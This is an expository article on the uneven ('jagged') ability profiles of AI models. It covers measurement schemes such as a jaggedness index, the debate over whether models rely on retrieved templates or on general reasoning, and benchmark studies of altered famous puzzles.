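# Uneven AI abilities: what they show about memorization and about when danger arrives

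## Uneven ability profiles and how they are measured

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI model's abilities across tasks, judged against the pattern of human abilities. A jagged model does well at some things that few people can do and badly at others that nearly everyone can do. Researchers disagree about what this pattern shows about how the models work, and about whether it makes them less dangerous. Both disagreements depend partly on how researchers define and measure unevenness.

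Results from the summer of 2026 show a typical contrast. In July two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had earned full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks. The olympiad's organisers graded both companies' entries, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put everyday questions to ten models, mostly in versions available that month. One question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but on average the models chose it 46% of the time,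 slightly less often than random guessing would. The olympiad entrants were not among the ten models, so the contrast is across the field, not within a single system.

### How developers train and test models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and computer code, in a stage called pretraining. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can check automatically, such as a correct numerical answer or a passed software test. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, explains that reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming but less well in creative writing or philosophy, where good and bad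 are harder to define. This difference is one of several proposed causes of jaggedness.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, makes benchmarks less reliable because a model may get the right answer from memory. A well-known question similar to the tyre question shows how quickly this can happen. In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread across social media after four chat assistants had all recommended walking. Models trained on later web text may have had both the puzzle and its answer in their training data, and Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated some of their scores.

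### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Researchers noticed that machine abilities were uneven long before language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning was easy for machines and basic perception was hard, the reverse of what people expect. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

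The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues published an experiment with business consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier". Some tasks lay inside the frontier, within AI's abilities, while others that looked about equally hard lay outside it. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted that he had come up with the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solved complex mathematical problems but failed at questions such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied by pointing to that paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have seen it before. O'Toole (2026) transcribes the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the 2023 paper probably inspired Karpathy's phrase.

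The two phrases differ slightly in meaning. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a boundary that workers cannot locate by judging how difficult a task looks. Karpathy made a claim about minds. He wrote that in people, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are strongly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood, but that in models they do not. His examples are now dated, and Metz reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others listed in 2024 and early 2025 are gone.

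### Three kinds of unevenness

The term has since taken on other meanings. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) collect uses that include larger models doing worse than smaller ones, accuracy falling when a model reasons for longer, and performance collapsing once a problem passes a certain complexity. The questions of memorization and danger require distinguishing only three phenomena: gaps between domains, failures on close variants of a solved problem, and inconsistent answers to the same question.

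Most people think of uneven AI ability as gaps between domains. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026), contrasts models' olympiad gold medals with their failure to tell the time reliably. Similar gaps also appear within a single domain. Mathur and colleagues asked models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, for as many sound and distinct ideas as they could produce on 155 open-ended scientific questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed-matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics, differences that a single score for "science" would average out.

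Failures on close variants are harder to notice. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a user can get a correct answer to one prompt, then a confident error on another that looks much the same. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions to catch this. The questions in each pair differ by a word or two, and the change reverses the sensible choice, as when a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. People who rated the questions chose the more demanding option in about 96% of cases where it was necessary and 10% where it was not. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time it was necessary, but also in 18% of cases where it was not. Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters on the difference between those two rates. However, questions were kept in the test based on the raters' agreement, which somewhat inflates the human score.

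Inconsistency means that the same input produces different answers on different runs. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked the car-wash question twenty times under each of three sets of surrounding instructions. With only a short reasoning template, the model recommended driving, the correct answer, all twenty times. When the template was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model recommended driving six times with one and never with the other. Only the condition with six correct answers shows inconsistency, because the model was always right in the first condition and always wrong in the last.

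A model's answers can vary more between runs when the task is open-ended. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models extract themes from the same batch of customer comments more than once and measured how much the themes changed. On a scale where 0 means no change, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706 with 100 comments. Two different lists of themes can both be reasonable, so these scores measure instability rather than error.

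An evaluator who asks each question only once cannot tell whether a model fails a variant consistently or got it wrong by chance. Li and colleagues therefore asked each model every question seven times, and their results show that the errors were mostly systematic. A model guessing at random would get both halves of a pair wrong about a quarter of the time, but across all ten models and 100 pairs, a model's usual answers were wrong on both halves only once.

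### The jaggedness profile and the index J

Morris and colleagues propose a way to quantify the gaps between domains. Their method starts with a list of tasks, which might be cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning (the leading psychological theories include ten to twenty), practical skills (one European catalogue lists about 14,000), or the tasks people actually use AI for. Each task is then given a human baseline, the mean and spread of scores among either the general adult population or experts.

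The model's score on task $i$, written $x_i$, is converted into a distance from the human mean $\mu_i$, counted in human standard deviations $\sigma_i$. Statisticians call this a z-score. To stop one enormous superhuman result from swamping everything else, the method clips the z-score at a limit $C$, for instance 3:

$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

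The set of clipped scores is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index $J$ is their standard deviation around their own mean $\bar{z}'$, over $N$ tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

$J$ ranges from 0 to $C$ and measures the spread of a model's abilities, not their overall level. A model that is one standard deviation worse than people at everything has a $J$ of 0, as does a model that is two standard deviations better at everything.

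The paper's worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a fifteen-question mathematics contest for American school students who did well in an earlier round. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from examples on coloured grids.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
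| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a normal curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks in roughly the top 3% of contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. Its two z-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from that mean, so $J$ is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the mean is 1.38 and $J$ is 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret the drop of about 0.6 as the model line becoming smoother, but they stress that the example is simplified and only illustrates the method.

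### What the index depends on

With two tasks, $J$ is half the distance between the two z-scores, and the apparent trend is fragile. If we added a third test on which both models scored two standard deviations below the human mean, $J$ would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would then be more jagged, because its strengths improved while its weakness stayed the same.

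The tests' maximum scores also affect $J$. A perfect AIME score corresponds to a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had almost nothing left to gain there, while its visual reasoning had plenty of room to catch up. A perfect ARC-AGI-1 score corresponds to only 1.57, so a model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a $J$ of 0.47. That remaining $J$ comes entirely from how human scores are distributed.

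Two tests of what sounds like the same ability can give very different results. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, also test whether models notice an unstated condition that makes a plan impossible. The best of their twelve models avoided the trap in 54.8% of items. DeepSeek V4 Pro came tenth with 14.4%, but it came first of ten in the paired test of Li and colleagues, where it was the only model to beat the human raters. The formats differ, since one test offers two options and the other requires the model to object, unprompted, to an impossible request. Wu and colleagues also kept items because a strong model had failed them, and they say that their benchmark exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how common these are. A model's score for "common sense" in an ability profile therefore depends on which test is used.

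The human baseline matters just as much. In the worked example, the mathematics scores are measured against selected contestants and the visual scores against a general sample, so the two z-scores are not directly comparable. Suppose instead that a typical adult solves one AIME problem, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both Gemini models would then score more than eight standard deviations above the mean in mathematics, the limit would reduce those z-scores to 3, and the two values of $J$ would rise to about 2.0 and 1.3. Without clipping, the older model's $J$ would be 4.6. The choice of limit, which Morris and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary, can therefore affect $J$ more than anything measured about the model. Clipping also means that an ability already past the limit can keep growing without changing the index.

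The measure is also least stable on tasks that nearly everyone can do, the kind that made jaggedness famous. Human scores on these tasks hardly vary, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates any shortfall. If a model answers a single question correctly half the time, its z-score is about −1.3 when 90% of adults get the question right and about −4.9 when 99% do, which the limit raises to −3.

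The profile is still useful despite these problems, but a value of $J$ can be interpreted only alongside its task list, baseline and limit. A change in $J$ between two models counts as a trend only if it is measured on many tasks, with some estimate of error. $J$ also leaves out two of the three kinds of unevenness, failures on close variants and inconsistent answers, because both are averaged into the score $x_i$ before $J$ is calculated.

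### People as the yardstick

By construction, the average human has a z-score of 0 on every task and a $J$ of 0. Morris and colleagues accept that this makes jaggedness an anthropocentric idea, and that a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. They use the average of a group because individual people are jagged too.

That averaging hides how uneven individual people's abilities are, which would be a useful comparison. A person's abilities are correlated but not identical. If the typical correlation between two tasks were 0.5, an ordinary person measured over many tasks would have a $J$ of about 0.7. Over two tasks, roughly one person in fourteen would show a gap as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 400 would show a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures assume that correlation and a normal curve, but they suggest that the natural reference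 point for a model is the range of $J$ among individual people, not zero. Karpathy's claim about correlated human abilities is essentially about that range.

Scores may also mean different things for people and machines. A memory test validated on people may not measure memory in a machine, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question that a century of building tests for humans cannot settle. Testing conditions also differ. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* draws on experts who took technical benchmarks under time limits and scored lower than leading models. It cautions that a model that matches experts on a benchmark may not be able to do their jobs.

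### Estimates since January 2026

Morris and colleagues left estimating $J$ for real models to future research, and no one appears to have since published a value over a full set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that compares AI systems with a human sample on ten cognitive faculties, but the profiles it shows are hypothetical.

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring a profile. It scored models on web-based tasks modelled on a children's intelligence test. GPT-5.4 was almost exactly average overall against the norms for thirteen-year-olds, with a z-score of 0.13. It scored 2.93 for verbal knowledge, 4.73 for working memory, and −3.20 for both visual and fluid reasoning (working out unfamiliar problems) and processing speed. Applying the formula to these four scores with a limit of 3 gives a $J$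 of about 2.98, almost the maximum. The same calculation gives about 2.4 against the norms for seven-year-olds, though the task scores also shifted slightly between the two settings. Some of the low scores may reflect trouble with operating a web page.

Other researchers have measured unevenness without people. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tests models on strategy games and measures how far a model's strength in one game departs from what its results in similar games would predict, after subtracting the effect of chance. This measure is closer to variant failure than $J$ is. The rankings of nine models correlated at 0.57 between random halves of the data, so the order is only moderately reliable. *ReLE* (2026) compares Chinese models over 22 areas and reports an "anisotropy index" of 0.74, meaning that scores in two areas correlate at only 0.26 on average. The index describes the models as a group and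 does not measure how uneven any one of them is.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places models and several tiers of human skill on four common scales. It finds that models have passed every human tier on scientific knowledge and have probably passed average humans, though not experts, on fluid intelligence. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had data, and the estimate relies on assumptions about how the human tiers are ordered. The fluid intelligence result is hard to square with GPT-5.4's score on a similarly named ability, which was three standard deviations below thirteen-year-olds. The two projects used different tasks, and until researchers agree on a common set, a model's weakest ability in one profile can be a modest strength in another.

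## Retrieval and general reasoning as explanations of unevenness

An ability profile shows which answers a model gets right, but models can reach the same right answer in very different ways. One common explanation of jaggedness, the retrieval account, is that models succeed mainly by recalling stored answers and solution templates or interpolating between them. The general-reasoning account is that models have learned procedures they can apply to problems unlike those in their training data. People who argue over the two accounts often use "memorization" for several different processes, which are easier to tell apart by looking at a single problem.

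### Four ways to get the same answer

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, discusses a school word problem in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). In the plain version, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 190.

A model could answer 190 by verbatim recall if its training data contained the exact problem and its answer. If Friday's number changes to 45, the right answer becomes 193, but that model still gives 190.

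The model could also retrieve a solution template. After training on many problems of this shape, it has stored a template that adds the two numbers, then adds twice the first. The template gives 190 for the original and 193 for the version with 45. It fails if the wording stays similar while the logic changes. If Oliver instead gives away twice as many kiwis on Sunday as he picked on Friday, he has 14 left, but the template still gives 190.

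A learned procedure that works only on some problems does better. The model might keep a running total and add or subtract as each sentence requires. This gives 190 for the original problem and 14 for the giveaway version, and it works just as well for coins or bus passengers. It fails when the problem gives the total and asks for the first number, because the running total has to start from that number. For example, it can't find how many kiwis Oliver picked on Friday if he picked 58 on Saturday, twice Friday's number on Sunday, and 190 in all.

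Reasoning that transfers widely would work from the relations between the quantities, in whatever order they appear. It would give 190 for the original problem and 44 for the backwards version, because three times Friday's number must equal 190 minus 58. It would also handle a counting rule invented for the prompt and explained there.

All four processes produce 190, so a correct answer to the original problem gives no evidence about which one was used. The retrieval account relies on verbatim recall and templates, while the general-reasoning account requires procedures that work well beyond the training problems. Much of the disagreement is about procedures that work on only a limited range of problems. Critics can call these elaborate templates, and defenders can call them imperfect reasoning.

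### The argument from unevenness to retrieval

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. A system that solves hard problems by general reasoning can also solve easier problems that need the same reasoning.
2. Models solve hard problems but fail easier ones that seem to need the same reasoning.
3. So models do not solve the hard problems by general reasoning.
4. The training data contain enormous numbers of problems with solutions, including many test questions.
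5. So models solve the hard problems mainly by retrieving stored answers and templates.

Four researchers have defended parts of this argument, but they stop at different steps.

Mitchell supports the early steps. Like Karpathy, she holds that related skills go together in people but not in AI. As evidence of contamination, she points out that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. That result is dated, but comparing problems from before and after a cutoff is still useful. Her conclusion is more cautious than step 5. She thinks that any internal models of the world these systems have are not like ours. She also describes a 2018 image classifier that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. This case does not fit the retrieval account, because the classifier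 was using a shortcut, which is neither a stored answer nor sound reasoning.

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that models learn superficial heuristics instead of the structure of problems. The most telling experiment it cites, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, used BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era. After training on logic puzzles, BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles generated in the same way. When the researchers drew puzzles from the same space of problems by a slightly different method, accuracy dropped, and on the harder puzzles it came close to chance. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first method that were missing from the second set.

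The experiment shows that a model can get a near-perfect test score without learning the underlying rule. It supports retrieval less strongly, because BERT solved puzzles it had never seen as long as they came from the same source as its training puzzles. That is closer to applying a procedure that works on a very narrow range of puzzles than to recall. Fodor gives more direct evidence of contamination in GPT-4's results on SciEval, a science benchmark. GPT-4's accuracy in physics was 65% on published questions and 26% on newly generated ones, though some of that gap could be because the two sets differ in difficulty.

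All of these results come from older models. Fodor doubted that the newer "reasoning models", which write out long chains of steps before answering, had overcome the problem. He thought they imitate reasoning steps from their training data and choose among them using learned heuristics. He acknowledged that the models were too new for anyone to have published a significant evaluation, so this part of his argument was theoretical.

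François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has stated the retrieval account most explicitly. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had designed ARC to resist memorization. In a 2023 post that Willison reproduces on his weblog, Chollet compared a language model to "a database of millions of vector programs" and a prompt to a search query. He meant that the model stores small programs, fetches the one that matches the prompt and runs it on the new input. On this account, the model retrieves templates rather than recalling text verbatim. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this "memorize, fetch, apply" and wrote that it could reach any level of skill with the right training data but could not adapt to anything new.

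The same article reported results that changed his view of some models. A preview version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. GPT-4o had managed 5%. Chollet concluded that the o-series could recombine stored programs into new ones while working on a problem, which earlier models could not do. However, OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet also wrote that o3's failures on some very easy tasks indicated that it differed fundamentally from human intelligence. That inference resembles the move from step 2 to step 3, but it does not reach step 5, because a system that builds new programs from old ones does more than retrieve them.

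Chollet has remained sceptical since then. In the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition, concludes that AI reasoning is still limited by "knowledge coverage", though it works reliably where knowledge is sufficient and feedback is verifiable. Chollet used stronger language about ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. He told Fast Company Middle East that models are lost in these games because "they are reliant on memorization and retrieval" and each game is unique.

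The best model scored about 0.5% on those games when they came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026). If failure on the games was evidence that models rely on retrieval, success should be evidence against that, unless developers trained the model on games similar enough to supply templates.

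Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem and memorizes all the proof techniques, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but to a greater degree.

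Sutskever's analogy suggests that the first student has learned a procedure that works on a limited range of problems, although the remark is often read as support for the retrieval account. After 10,000 hours of practice, that student can implement algorithms quickly and correctly on new competition problems without looking up answers, and is weak only in other kinds of work. Sutskever offered two possible explanations of jaggedness, and neither involves stored answers. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or companies may design the training around the tests on which they want good results, which would matter most if models generalize poorly. He also wondered, without settling the question, whether mistakes occur where the pretraining data happen to give less support.

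### The case for general procedures

Sutskever has also made the main argument on the other side. In a 2023 interview that The Yale Review quotes, he said that a network trained to predict the next word accurately is "learning a world model", because accurate prediction requires knowing about the people and things that the text describes. He still held much of this view in 2025, telling Patel that pretraining data is "the whole world as projected by people onto text" and that more pretraining improves a model more or less uniformly at everything. His two positions are compatible, because a model can learn real procedures from text but need far more examples than a person does and end up with procedures that work in fewer cases.

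The kiwi problem shows why learning to predict text might lead a model to learn procedures. If the numbers for Friday and Saturday can each be anything from 1 to 999, the problem has 998,001 versions. Storing an answer to each would use a great deal of a model's capacity, while doubling and adding solves them all. Training that rewards accurate prediction from a limited number of parameters should therefore favour the procedure over stored answers, especially since most versions would never have appeared in the training text.

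This argument is strong against verbatim recall but much weaker against templates, because a single template also covers all 998,001 versions. To argue for general reasoning over templates, a defender has to apply the same argument to the templates themselves. There are a great many, and a method for working with relations between quantities would replace most of them. Training may or may not produce such a method. BERT's training did not, because BERT could use a shortcut to predict the answers it was scored on.

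Defenders of general reasoning can also reject step 1, which is true only if nothing besides reasoning can go wrong on the easier problem. A mathematician can misread a question and get it wrong while still being able to reason. Similarly, a model with general procedures could fail an easy task because it lacks a fact, overlooks a condition or has had little training on that kind of task.

### Gans's model of gaps in knowledge

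The economist Joshua Gans has put the idea of limited knowledge coverage into mathematical form. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct numerical answer, and the correct answers wander randomly along the line, in what mathematicians call Brownian motion. The farther apart two tasks are, the more their answers tend to differ. The AI system knows the answers at scattered points and estimates the rest by drawing a straight line between the nearest two. For a task $x$ between the known points $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$, the expected squared error is

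$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x - x_i)(x_{i+1} - x)}{x_{i+1} - x_i}$$

In a gap of length $X$ between two neighboring known points, the error is zero at both ends, reaches a maximum of $X/4$ halfway between them, and averages $X/6$.

Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The formula gives an average error of 1.13 for someone whose tasks fall evenly along the line, compared with 0.83 for an evaluator who samples each gap equally. If the known points are scattered at random with density $\lambda$, the user's average error is $1/(3\lambda)$, twice the $1/(6\lambda)$ calculated from the average gap.

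More knowledge reduces the errors but does not even them out. Doubling the number of known points shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Longer reasoning has a different effect. Gans treats it as a second, noisy estimate of the answer, with an error of its own, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Combining the two estimates gives an error of

$$\sigma_T^2(x) = \frac{\sigma^2(x)\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

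which can never exceed $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 1, the error in the middle of an 8-metre span falls from 2 to 0.67, and in the middle of a 2-metre span from 0.5 to 0.33. The worst tasks improve most, but they are still the worst.

Gans's model shows that gaps in coverage would be enough to make reliability uneven. It is not evidence that language models work by retrieval, because Gans assumes the gaps and does not specify what creates the reliable points. Those points could be memorized examples or areas where a language model learned a good procedure from dense training data.

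The formula also has trouble explaining failures on altered problems, which are familiar problems changed slightly so that the familiar answer is wrong, as when Oliver gives kiwis away instead of picking more. According to the formula, error should be lowest close to a known point, but an altered problem is worded almost exactly like one the system knows well. Two questions with nearly the same wording may still be far apart as tasks, but then the formula can't predict anything about them until someone finds an independent way to measure the distance.

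### When unevenness counts as evidence

An observation supports one account over another only if the two accounts give it different probabilities. Let $R$ be the retrieval account, $G$ the general-reasoning account and $E$ the observation. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone considers the retrieval and general-reasoning accounts equally likely, then learns that a model fails some easy tasks. If the retrieval account is true, the probability of such failures is, say, 0.9. If the general-reasoning account is true, it might be 0.8, because a model with general procedures could also fail easy tasks for many other reasons. The probability of the retrieval account then rises only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

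A long list of embarrassing failures adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten independent failures, each with the same ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, would together raise the probability to about 0.76. But the failures are not independent, because once a model is known to be uneven, both accounts predict that people who look for more failures will find them.

Comparing the altered problem with a reworded control can be far more informative. The control has the same logic but a different setting, so that it does not prompt recall of the familiar original. For the kiwi giveaway, the control could be a warehouse that receives 44 crates and then 58, and ships out twice the first delivery. The correct answer to both problems is 14. A model that answers 190 for the kiwis and 14 for the crates can evidently do the arithmetic and follow the logic, so the familiar kiwi problem is the most likely cause of its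 error. If this pattern has a probability of 0.8 under the retrieval account and 0.2 under the general-reasoning account, and the two accounts start out equally likely, observing it raises the probability of the retrieval account from 0.5 to 0.8.

Even this result is ambiguous, because the model did solve the control. If the model only retrieves, another stored template must have covered the crates. A simpler explanation is that the same model retrieves on some tasks and reasons on others. Suppose the pattern also has a probability of 0.8 under this mixed view, and that all three views start out equally likely. After the experiment, the retrieval and mixed views each have a probability of about 0.44, and the general-reasoning view has 0.11. The experiment is evidence against the view that models always reason, but it can't show whether they always retrieve or only sometimes do.

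The mixed view is close to Chollet's account of o3, in which the model draws on stored programs but can also assemble new ones. Its drawback is that it can fit almost any result unless its supporters say in advance which tasks will trigger retrieval. The most natural candidate for a trigger is closeness to a famous problem. A model would tend to give the stored answer when a question strongly resembles one that is common in its training data, and to work the answer out otherwise.

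Four kinds of test can help separate the three views, though each has a weakness. Rewording a problem can make it harder to understand as well as less familiar. Problems that are common in the training data may also be easier, so a test that links frequency to success must control for difficulty. Longer thinking can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reasoning it contains. Fodor cites an experiment in which training a Llama model to write out its steps raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%, but replacing the steps with meaningless filler still gave 94%. A model can't have stored the answer to a problem that nobody has solved before, but it could still have stored a template that happens to fit.

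The table gives a simple version of each view. If the retrieval account allowed sufficiently flexible templates, it would make nearly the same predictions as the general-reasoning account, and the two would differ mostly in name.

| What researchers vary | Retrieval account | General-reasoning account | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording, with the logic unchanged | Accuracy falls as the wording moves away from stored examples | Accuracy barely changes if the new wording is equally clear | Accuracy falls on some tasks and holds on others; on altered versions of famous problems, rewording raises it |
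| How common the original is in the training data | Common problems have much higher accuracy, and their altered versions attract the familiar wrong answer | Frequency matters little among problems of equal difficulty | Frequency matters most for famous problems and their close variants |
| Longer thinking | Little gain where no stored solution fits | Gains on unfamiliar problems that need many steps | Gains where the model replaces a recalled answer with one it works out |
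| Truly new problems | Failure, except where an old template happens to fit | Success about as often as on familiar problems of equal difficulty | Success where a learned procedure applies, and failure where the model depends on recall |

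## Models that solve a famous problem and fail an easier version

In a well-known logic puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must work out whether all of them can end up the same colour.

They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. The difference between any two counts therefore stays the same or changes by 3. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must both reach 0, so their difference must also be 0. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and since none of these is a multiple of 3, none can ever become 0.

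The chameleon puzzle is trivial with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial with as few changes to the text as possible, then gave both versions to ten models. All ten did worse on the easy versions, which the researchers call "unpuzzles".

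For 64 of the altered puzzles, they also made a reworded control. The control for the chameleon puzzle has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off as the purple and yellow chameleons did, so the answer is again yes.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A dash means that the model was not in that part of the study.

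| Model | Original (97) | Altered (97) | Original (64) | Altered (64) | Reworded control (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 66 | 36 | 48 |
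| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, the drop from original to altered puzzles ranged from 13.4 percentage points for o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the smaller set, all nine models did better on the reworded control (62% on average) than on the altered puzzle (52%).

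The two halves of the table are not comparable, so comparisons within each half are safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of the 97 originals, so it must have solved at least 58 of the subset of 64, or 91%, yet its score on that subset is 72%. Human annotators graded the full set, while the researchers chose the subset because a program could check the answers, so stricter grading may explain the difference.

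### What the reworded control isolates

As in the kiwi and crate examples, the control separates difficulty with the logic from errors caused by recognizing the famous original. The average gain of about 10 points is therefore an estimate of how much the resemblance lowers scores.

The estimate is rough. For o3, the 5-point gain is about three puzzles. The agreement among nine models is more convincing, but they aren't nine independent experiments, because they all answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text.

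The control could also understate the effect, because the football problem has the same structure as the chameleon puzzle and a model might recognize it despite the new setting. On the other hand, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the controls, which the researchers then checked and edited, so some of the gain could come from clearer wording than in the original puzzles. But the two drafting models did not gain unusually much, and GPT-4o, which wrote none of the controls, gained the most.

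Models still failed more than a third of the controls, although the answers were supposed to be obvious. Strict grading may explain some of those failures. The rest suggest that models have trouble with easy problems even when there is no famous puzzle to mislead them.

The models' written solutions are more direct evidence of retrieval. Four annotators read the solutions of eight models and marked any step or assumption that belonged to the original puzzle. Of o1's 39 wrong answers on the altered set, 32 contained such material, and 22 of those were almost identical to the original solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 36 wrong answers, of which 30 contained material from the original puzzle and 20 nearly copied the original solution.

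Even correct answers sometimes showed the same influence. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it used the argument about remainders. That argument shows only that an all-maroon island isn't ruled out, not how to reach one, and o1 never mentioned pairing off the purple and yellow chameleons.

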